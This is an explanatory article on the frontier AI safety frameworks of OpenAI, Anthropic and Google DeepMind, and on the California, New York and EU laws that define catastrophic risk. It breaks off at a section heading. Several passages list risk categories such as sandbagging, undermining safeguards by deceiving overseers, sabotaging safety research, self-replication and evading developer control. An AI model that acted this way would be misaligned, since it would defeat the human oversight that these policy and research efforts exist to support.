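# Which catastrophic risks AI developers plan for, from phishing to nuclear weapons

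## Where the lists of catastrophic risks came from

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents naming the catastrophic harms they test those models for. The lists differ, but most include biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic published the first such document in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published one, and California and the European Union had begun to require them by law.

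### The vocabulary, through one example

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A *safety framework* is a developer's published document that sets out which severe risks it assesses in its frontier models and what it will do about them. Titles vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), but the main parts are similar. A bioweapons example in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) shows how these parts fit together. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research organisation that studies how to test models for dangerous abilities.

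In METR's example, the *risk category*, or named kind of harm, is biological weapons. A developer can't test for a risk from its name alone, so the next step is a *threat model*, a specific account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and what the AI contributes. Here, the threat comes from would-be terrorists who lack training in biology. Someone with enough expertise could probably already build a dangerous bioweapon. METR worried that a future language model might make that expertise available to anyone by guiding novices through laboratory protocols in detail.

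*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available tools. A model that only repeats what is in a textbook provides no uplift. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. METR didn't specify the exact level in its example, but the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) set one threshold at a model whose help would let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a biological or similar threat.

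The developer then tests whether the model crosses the line. If it does, the developer needs *safeguards*, and METR asked for two kinds. The first kind prevents users from getting the dangerous help. The model can refuse, or the developer can monitor what people ask or restrict who may ask. The second kind protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief with a copy could run it without those restrictions. If the developer cannot stop misuse, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security improves.

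The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recommends this "if-then" structure for risks that have not yet materialised, because it settles in advance what will trigger stronger measures. The Forum is the developers' industry body. METR also saw a political advantage in stopping development only if tests find signs of danger, because people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and people who think it is too early to worry can then sign the same document. This works only if the tests are accurate, and METR conceded that nobody could yet promise tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms.

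### From the extinction statement to the first framework

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, added that the world also had to deal with immediate risks such as malicious use and misinformation. The statement carried great authority, but it gave companies almost nothing to act on because it did not describe how AI could cause extinction.

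*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the same month, had described some of the routes. The group, drawn from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, listed nine dangerous capabilities that a laboratory can devise tests for, including cyber-offence, persuasion, weapons acquisition, AI development and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to escape its surroundings and run copies of itself. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities were sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it pursued aims its makers did not intend. They deliberately left out harms that depend mostly on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because testing a model reveals less about them.

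Anthropic (2023) drew a similar boundary in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September. The policy covered large-scale devastation that an AI model causes directly. Anthropic called AI's indirect part in broader social processes important but outside the policy's scope. The policy named two sources of catastrophe. One was misuse, for example by people seeking help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other was autonomy and replication, in which a model might spread and act against its designers' intentions without anyone meaning harm.

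Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels for American laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, on the second level. A model at this level might give information related to weapons, but nothing better than a search engine would provide, or nothing reliable enough to be much use. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities.

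Anthropic measured added risk against search engines and textbooks. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from the comparison, so that developers could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Anthropic left the higher levels undefined and admitted to "building the airplane while flying it," since those levels, unlike biosafety levels for existing pathogens, referred to systems nobody had built.

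METR, whose staff had advised Anthropic, published its explainer a week later and wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It reworded that passage on 26 October, after some readers worried that people would think METR was offering such policies as a substitute for regulation.

### The October list and its reception

On that same day, 26 October 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness under Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning researcher from MIT. Its task was to track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks in several categories, of which the company named four:

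- individualized persuasion
- cybersecurity
- CBRN threats
- autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles

The announcement named four risks but included no threat models, so readers had to imagine how AI could lead to each one. OpenAI also used "frontier" for models that would be more capable than the best then in existence, so much of the list concerned models that no reader had seen.

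Slashdot's *OpenAI Forms Team To Study 'Catastrophic' AI Risks, Including Nuclear Threats* excerpted a report from the technology publication TechCrunch. The reporter described dangers ranging from AI's ability to fool people, "like in phishing attacks", to its ability to write malicious code, but said some categories seemed more "far-fetched" than others, giving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as the example. The reporter was surprised that OpenAI might go as far as spending money on "scenarios straight out of sci-fi dystopian novels".

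The contrast between phishing and nuclear weapons came partly from the reporting. TechCrunch added phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords or money, as an example of persuasion; OpenAI's announcement didn't mention it. Nuclear weapons were included as part of the standard category "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" (CBRN), which groups weapons that differ greatly in difficulty. Still, the reporter had read the list correctly. When OpenAI defined its categories two months later, it mentioned scams and spear phishing (phishing aimed at a chosen person) under persuasion and kept nuclear threats on the list.

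Al-Sibai was less polite in *OpenAI Team Tasked With Stopping AI From Triggering Nuclear Armageddon*, for the website Futurism. She found it ironic that a company profiting hugely from AI would promise to prevent the worst it could do, "without actually explaining how". She also thought building smarter AI was an odd way to stop AI from ending the world. Her headline suggested a machine that starts a nuclear war, whereas OpenAI's later definition concerned people who make weapons with a model's help.

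GZERO Media's *OpenAI vs. catastrophic AI* praised the company for trying to keep its products from becoming a nuclear threat, "something most companies don't need to worry about", and interpreted the team as a signal to regulators that OpenAI was already regulating itself. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the outlet that he believed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was serious, but Reiners did not expect self-regulation to deter governments from making their own rules.

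In London, also on 26 October, the British prime minister argued that governments should do some of the testing. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, and that the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He announced a state AI Safety Institute. The dangers he listed included chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse, with loss of human control over AI as the most unlikely and extreme case. The speech came a week before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the day of the speech, the Institute for Government (2023) reported that the summit was being criticised for a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks".

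These reactions raised the questions of which risks belong on the same list and who decides, and neither has been settled. Phishing is a present harm, familiar to anyone with an email account, whereas a nuclear weapon built with a chatbot's help is a speculative scenario, because people can describe a mechanism but nobody has observed a case. OpenAI had chosen the categories for its own products, and Sunak's somewhat different list showed that a government might choose others.

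### OpenAI's answers in December

Mądry (2023) addressed the charge of speculation on 6 December in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, before a forum of the United States Senate. He said that the team wanted to move the discussion "beyond hypothetical scenarios" to measurement and prediction from data. The Preparedness Framework followed on 18 December. It kept the four categories, but broadened autonomous replication into a category called model autonomy, and gave each category a risk scale of low, medium, high and critical.

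OpenAI's scale for persuasion covered both scams and catastrophes. A model rated low wrote material about as persuasive as a poor article. One rated medium matched ordinary human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, which OpenAI noted would already significantly help typical scams. A model rated high was as influential as someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or lower. The framework therefore allowed OpenAI to release a model that was useful to phishers.

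OpenAI called its estimates of these levels "speculative" and its list of categories "almost certainly not exhaustive". It described the list as an attempt at the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe the company could reasonably envision. It also set up an ongoing search for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet thought to track.

One part of that search was a public competition that OpenAI opened in October, with prizes of $25,000 in credit for using its models. Hundreds of people entered. The company graded the entries on technical rigour, uniqueness, scale of potential damage and clarity. The winning ideas included provoking a financial crisis in a strategically important country, crashing planes through their radio frequencies, and tampering with patients' drug doses. But about 70 per cent of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could help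 with malicious persuasion, which was already on the list and was the category closest to everyday deceit.

The framework kept decisions within OpenAI. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* explains that the Preparedness team scored each model, and a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the scores and made recommendations. The chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms and could override the group, but the board could overrule the chief executive. OpenAI planned outside audits but gave no outsider a vote.

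### From voluntary lists to legal duties

The format spread through a summit in Seoul, where sixteen organisations agreed on 21 May 2024 to publish their own safety frameworks under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, but the text named no risk categories. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among those without one.

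Governments then began to regulate these risks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets safety requirements for general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in 2025 gives developers guidance on meeting them. Companies that sign the code commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do. Under both the California and EU rules, developers still set the thresholds themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judged it too early to assess the rules' effects in detail.

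## How severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic

California lets developers set their own capability thresholds, but it defines the harm they must plan for as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI sets its own threshold at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's policy gives no general number. A disaster can therefore count as catastrophic under California law and still fall well below OpenAI's threshold.

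### The definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document from 2023, covers risks of "severe harm", which a footnote defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it uses other safety measures for lesser harms.

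In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a much lower threshold. It explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, and covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI still uses the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, and notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

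Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" to cover the worst things advanced AI might do, such as endangering humanity's survival or causing a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses numerical thresholds set by statute in separate compliance documents. The closest the policy comes to a threshold of its own is a footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons, which refers to an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. However, in its advice to governments the month before this version took effect, Anthropic (2026) recommended a legal definition in line with California's. The two positions are compatible because a regulator needs a threshold that a court can apply, while a company may want its policy to focus on the few dangers it fears most.

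California's line is in Senate Bill 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to harm above the bar. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

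- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor first signed in December 2025, originally covered "critical harm", meaning 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws, explains that amendments of 27 March 2026 replaced this definition with California's from 1 January 2027. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows SB 53 almost word for word. California also changed its threshold while drafting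 SB 53. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft set it at more than 100 people.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a numerical threshold for harm. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example through products that other companies build on the model.

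### What the numbers count

If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, OpenAI's 2025 threshold is 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for financial damage. Part of the gap may exist because OpenAI's framework places stricter limits on developing and releasing models. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a "high" capability threshold until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the "critical" threshold, it halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. Similarly, New York's original act barred developers from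 deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators removed that ban when they lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50.

The thresholds also cover different kinds of loss. OpenAI's 2025 figure is for "economic damage", which would naturally include sales and wages lost in a long blackout. California's SB 53 covers only property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, so stolen money and destroyed data should qualify, but the law excludes any fall in the value of shares.

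OpenAI's 2026 wording differs from SB 53 on injuries. OpenAI gives the figure as "greater than 50 fatalities", whereas California counts deaths and serious injuries together. If terrorists released a toxic gas that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200, the count would be 210 under California's law, about four times the threshold of 50, but only 10 under OpenAI's wording. The difference probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI introduces its figures with "including", which makes them examples rather than a complete definition, and its introduction adopts California's meaning of catastrophic risk and the EU's meaning of systemic risk. However, an employee who remembered only OpenAI's figure would leave out serious injuries.

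### Foreseeability, contribution and conduct

All these definitions concern risks, so a developer has duties before anyone is hurt. How likely the harm must be is much less clear. SB 53 covers a risk that is "foreseeable and material" but attaches no probability to either word. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but its definitions don't explain how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. New York's original bill was stricter and required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That test would have excluded many of the risks that safety frameworks are meant to address. For example, a pandemic started with a chatbot's help is foreseeable, because people have described how it might happen, but it isn't probable for any given model.

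The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also includes "actual" negative effects, so a harm that is already happening can qualify. Under the same article, the death of one person can count as a "serious incident" involving an AI system.

"Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the only or main cause, though SB 53 does not define the phrase. The law does not hold a developer responsible for information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer in California therefore can't argue that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer, an excuse that Anthropic's 2023 policy also ruled out. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity, however many people it harms.

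SB 53's list of conduct includes cyberattacks and crimes only if the model commits them with no meaningful human oversight. If a gang uses a model to write malicious code but directs the attack itself, the attack falls outside this part of the law, however much damage it does. For weapons, expert-level help to a human is enough, but the weapon has to be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. A bombing with ordinary explosives that people plan with a model's help is not on the list. OpenAI's 2026 framework covers more cyberattacks, because it includes help that makes them easier for malicious people to carry out.

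### Four invented events

Four hypothetical events show how much the wording of a definition affects which harms count as catastrophic. In each, a frontier model contributed materially to a harm that its developer could have foreseen.

In the first of four hypothetical cases, an unsupervised AI agent defrauds a million people of $2,000 each over a year, for a total of $2 billion. In the second, another unsupervised agent carries out a cyberattack that destroys data and equipment worth $5 billion. In the third, terrorists get expert-level help from a model to make a nerve agent and kill 60 people. In the fourth, a group uses similar help to engineer a virus and then releases it, causing a pandemic that kills five million.

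| Event | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million frauds, $2 billion in total | No | Not by its numbers | No | No | Possibly |
| Cyberattack, $5 billion | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Nerve-agent attack, 60 dead | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Engineered pandemic, 5 million dead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

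The frauds total $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident, and each $2,000 theft is its own incident. The frauds meet the rest of the definition, since it lists theft "by false pretense" and no human oversaw the agent. The state's attorney general might argue that a year's work by one agent is a single incident, because SB 53 doesn't define "incident". The drafting history weakens that argument. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that an earlier version covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the legislature kept only "single incident" in the final law.

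The EU's AI Act does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and frauds that reach a million victims could well have a significant impact on the market. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If a model from two years earlier could have run the same scam equally well, a developer could argue that the frontier model created no systemic risk.

The cyberattack easily meets the threshold in California's SB 53, but small changes to the facts would exclude it. SB 53 would not cover the attack if a human hacker had directed the agent, though OpenAI's 2026 framework still would. The attack would also fall below the threshold if $4.5 billion of the loss had been a drop in the victims' share prices, because SB 53 would count only the remaining $500 million. The attack is too small for OpenAI's 2025 framework in any case, because its $5 billion loss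 is one-fortieth of $200 billion.

The nerve-agent attack shows that a company's safeguards may still apply to a harm below its bar. Sixty deaths are far below OpenAI's "thousands". But OpenAI tests what a model can do, and a model that could give novices meaningful help in making known chemical weapons crosses its "high" threshold however many people a particular attack would kill. Anthropic likewise plans safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Filters that block requests for help with a large attack would probably block requests for help with this smaller one too. The bar matters more for which categories of harm a company tests for and what it must report.

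The pandemic counts as catastrophic under every definition, even though its victims die over many months and in many countries. All the deaths can be traced to one release, which is naturally read as a "single incident". The "single incident" clause therefore covers slow disasters but not disasters with many separate causes.

### Catastrophes that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that a catastrophe with many causes could be as permanent as one with a single cause. In what she calls the decisive view, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing the world's resources, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the accumulative view, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that each leave society less able to absorb the next, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this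 with climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and insecure household devices have given criminals a way into essential systems. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust what they are told, so governments struggle to restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

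SB 53 would cover the cyberattack in this story, as long as no human directed it, but not most of what turned a blackout into a collapse. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused a terrible month but not a collapse. Deleting the single-incident clause would not fully solve the problem, because the earlier damage came from many systems, presumably built by many companies. Each developer could say that its own model had not contributed materially to the collapse.

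Kasirzadeh's argument concerns existential risk, though she allows for a weaker version about catastrophes in general. She uses a thought experiment and analogies with financial shocks and failing power grids to show one way such a catastrophe could happen, but she doesn't estimate how likely it is. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, she replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. That makes a global crisis easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible.

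The practical argument for the clause is that a framework needs triggers a developer can test. OpenAI's conditions for tracking a category of risk include that tests can closely follow the potential for harm, and that the harm would be immediate or irremediable. Before release, a developer can have a model try to break into a well-defended network and see whether it succeeds. No comparable test shows how much the model, combined with everyone else's, will erode public trust over ten years, so nobody could tell whether a company had kept a promise to stop when trust fell too low.

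Kasirzadeh accepts part of this. She leaves the choice of critical thresholds to later work and lists measuring accumulating risks as an open problem. But she thinks the difficulty is a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes a network of oversight bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. This network would operate alongside central control of the most advanced AI. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), she also recommends that companies draw on more varied expert views of what catastrophes look like and what causes them. She wants other risk frameworks to complement the companies' own, so she does not expect a developer on its own to measure the health of society.

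Developers need triggers they can test, which is a good reason not to make a release depend on something as diffuse as public trust. It is a weaker reason for the single-incident clause, because a running total can be tested too. A developer could add up the losses that investigators trace to its model over twelve months and act when they pass $1 billion. Investigators would miss some losses, but the million frauds could then count toward the total.

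Such a trigger would work only after release, once people had lost money. OpenAI already favours acting after release for many risks of harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort people's behaviour on a large scale. It lists the category in its 2026 framework but considers monitoring after release a better response to many of these risks than testing beforehand. A warning after the harm has begun could still spare most victims of a year-long fraud, though it would come too late for an engineered virus.

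## How a candidate risk gets onto the list

A developer may leave a risk off its list even if the harm could be catastrophic. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, including severity. Anthropic weighs how much damage a risk might do, how likely that damage is, and what AI adds to it. Both companies also have to decide what to compare a model with. If they compare it with a recent baseline that already includes a danger, they may not count that danger as something the model adds.

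### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI set out five criteria in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, crediting Meta's framework as a partial source. A risk must meet all five to get onto the list.

A risk is *plausible* if someone can identify a causal pathway from the model's abilities to severe harm. The harm doesn't need to have happened before, and OpenAI notes that unprecedented harms may still call for significant safeguards. For example, a novice could follow a model's laboratory instructions, make a known toxin and release it. The claim "AI destroys civilisation" is too vague to count as a pathway because it gives none of the steps that lead to the harm.

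*Measurable* means that OpenAI can build or borrow tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm. For example, a test can show whether a model can solve the laboratory problems that would otherwise stop someone from starting an epidemic, although it can't show whether anyone will start one.

*Severe* means that at least one plausible threat model in the area leads to harm above OpenAI's bar. This overlaps heavily with "plausible", which already requires a pathway to severe harm. In practice, an ability meets both criteria if someone can explain, step by step, how it could lead to a disaster of that size.

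A risk is *net new* if people cannot cause the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests comparing against the tools available in 2021. The criterion is easier to meet than its name implies, because the "outcome" includes its scale, its cost and who causes it. Governments made nerve agents long before frontier AI existed, but a nerve agent made by someone with one undergraduate chemistry course would still count as new.

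A harm is *instantaneous or irremediable* if people feel it at once, or if nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way. An attack that cuts the power to hospitals does immediate harm. An engineered virus might take months to kill most of its victims, but nobody can recall it. A harm that develops slowly enough for people to notice and correct it does not qualify, because OpenAI can deal with it as it appears. The list is meant to pick out risks that the company should prepare for in advance, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

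### Tracked Categories and Research Categories

Three areas met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI calls these Tracked Categories and tests for them before every release the framework covers. If a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI must apply safeguards.

OpenAI responded to such a trigger in August 2026, when it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which was also a reaction to a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold,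 and applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level.

Five other areas became Research Categories, which OpenAI considers potential contributors to severe harm although they do not meet all the criteria:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
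- sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or models that oversee it
- nuclear and radiological weapons

For these, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests, review the findings periodically and share summaries "where feasible". None of them has a threshold that automatically requires safeguards, but OpenAI lists a potential response to each. For instance, if a model is capable of long-range autonomy and has crossed a threshold in a Tracked Category, the company may require a report on safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour.

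A critical post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new categories but said it was unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure them. OpenAI has promised to publish test results only for Tracked Categories, so outsiders can't tell whether it is studying a Research Category closely or has neglected it.

Persuasion, one of the four original categories, ended up on neither list.

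### How Anthropic chooses

Anthropic has no fixed threshold for choosing which risks to assess, but its policy requires each of its regular risk reports to state how the company chose them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the current policy, does so in an appendix. The company argues that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards than spreading its staff across many. It prioritizes threats that are both highly likely and potentially very damaging, and in which AI has a clear role beyond that of other technologies and background conditions.

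One way to combine damage and likelihood is to multiply them, which gives the "expected" damage. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this and sometimes reasons informally. With this method, a risk can get onto the list even if it might not kill anyone directly. One example is sabotage, in which a model working inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, such as by altering the results of safety research. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe is 2 per cent and sabotage raises it to 3. The extra percentage point is half the original risk, so by Anthropic's reasoning the expected harm from sabotage is about half that of the catastrophe itself. Sabotage is one of the four risks in the report, whereas the nearest equivalent at OpenAI, undermining safeguards, is a Research Category. OpenAI uses that group partly for abilities that cause no direct harm but could weaken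 its defences against other risks.

Anthropic also gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or done little damage, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that. Finally, it considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and how hard it would be to get early warning.

In June 2026, when Anthropic advised governments on what the law should cover, it used a shorter test: whether the harm would be grave and hard to undo, and whether frontier AI could plausibly make it possible soon. Four risks met the test: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. The company's February report had used a similar test but listed different risks. Its four categories did not include cyberattack, and one of them covered chemical weapons along with biological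 ones, whereas the June list left chemical weapons out. Some of the difference may come from the change of audience, since a law has to cover every large developer and a company's report covers only its own models.

### Searching for risks not yet on the list

Both companies' criteria apply only to risks that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a search for "unknown unknowns", but the 2025 version dropped that category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the change, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

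Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names levels of ability at which a frontier model could pose severe risks unless the company takes additional measures. When it introduced its first framework in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it found these levels by researching the paths to severe harm in high-risk areas, then working out the least ability a model would need to play a part. In its September 2025 update, the company added that its assessments include "systematic risk identification". The same update added harmful manipulation as a risk, after research on how generative AI manipulates people and five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, concluded that the framework still depends on internal judgment with little external accountability.

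The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring the companies that sign it to look for risks beyond the fixed set they must assess. Validaitor, an AI governance company, explains that the search begins with broad types of risk, such as risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The developer lists the risks its model could pose under each type, drawing on sources such as market analyses and research literature. It then decides which of them are systemic by examining characteristics such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must repeat the wider process of assessing and reducing risk until every identified risk is acceptable.

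Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) will also often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A company can't meet that standard by asking a few employees about other risks. But developers still judge which candidates count, so two diligent companies could search in the same way and add different risks to their lists.

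### The choice of baseline

"Net new" and Anthropic's "clear role for AI" both depend on *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools or other developers' models already allow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known case for this measure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were writing about open models, whose weights anyone can download, and proposals to restrict them. They argued that showing someone could use an open model to plan an attack is not enough. An analyst should describe the threat, establish how large it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it, then estimate what the models add and how easily society could defend against the addition, stating the assumptions behind the estimate.

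When they applied this standard to published studies, they found that the research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was too thin to establish the marginal risk. Many studies had shown that a model would produce dangerous information but had not checked whether a web search would produce it too. This finding about the evidence in early 2024 did not show that the added risk was small, and models have become far more capable since.

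It is straightforward to compare a model with a web search, which changes little from year to year, but harder to compare it with other AI models, which keep improving. In an example with invented figures, a novice has a 1 per cent chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, three models come out in turn, and a developer requires strong safeguards for any model that adds at least 5 percentage points to the novice's chance.

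| | Novice's chance of success | Added to 2021 tools | Added to the best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Model B | 7% | 6 points | 3 points |
| Model C | 10% | 9 points | 3 points |

Models B and C need safeguards when measured against a 2021 baseline, but none of the models does when each is measured against the best earlier one, even though the novice's chances have risen tenfold. This can happen without any developer falsifying anything, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

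OpenAI prevents this for the risks it measures against a fixed date. It gives 2021 as an example baseline for deciding whether a risk is net new, and uses the same year in its "high" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. For AI self-improvement, it compares its researchers' output with that of 2024. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This later baseline already includes any help those models gave, so that help doesn't count toward the threshold.

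A reasonable argument for a newer baseline is that if a rival has released a model that gives the same dangerous help with no safeguards, blocking that help in one's own model protects few people and inconveniences legitimate users such as biologists. A moving baseline shows what difference a release will make, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to go ahead. But only a fixed baseline shows how much danger AI has added to the world since a certain date, and if every developer relies on a moving one alone, nobody is responsible for that total.

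Both companies can now cite what rivals do to justify some of their decisions. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses doubt that the company would keep its promise to remain more protective, but argues that a public promise is better than none.

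Anthropic ruled out comparisons with rivals' models in 2023 but reversed that position in 2026. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its risk reports now assess the risk its own systems add and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If the industry-wide risk is high and the company relies heavily on the argument that its own systems add little to it, going ahead requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company can still disregard the industry-wide risk when making a decision, but the risk remains in its published reports.

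### The demotion of autonomous replication

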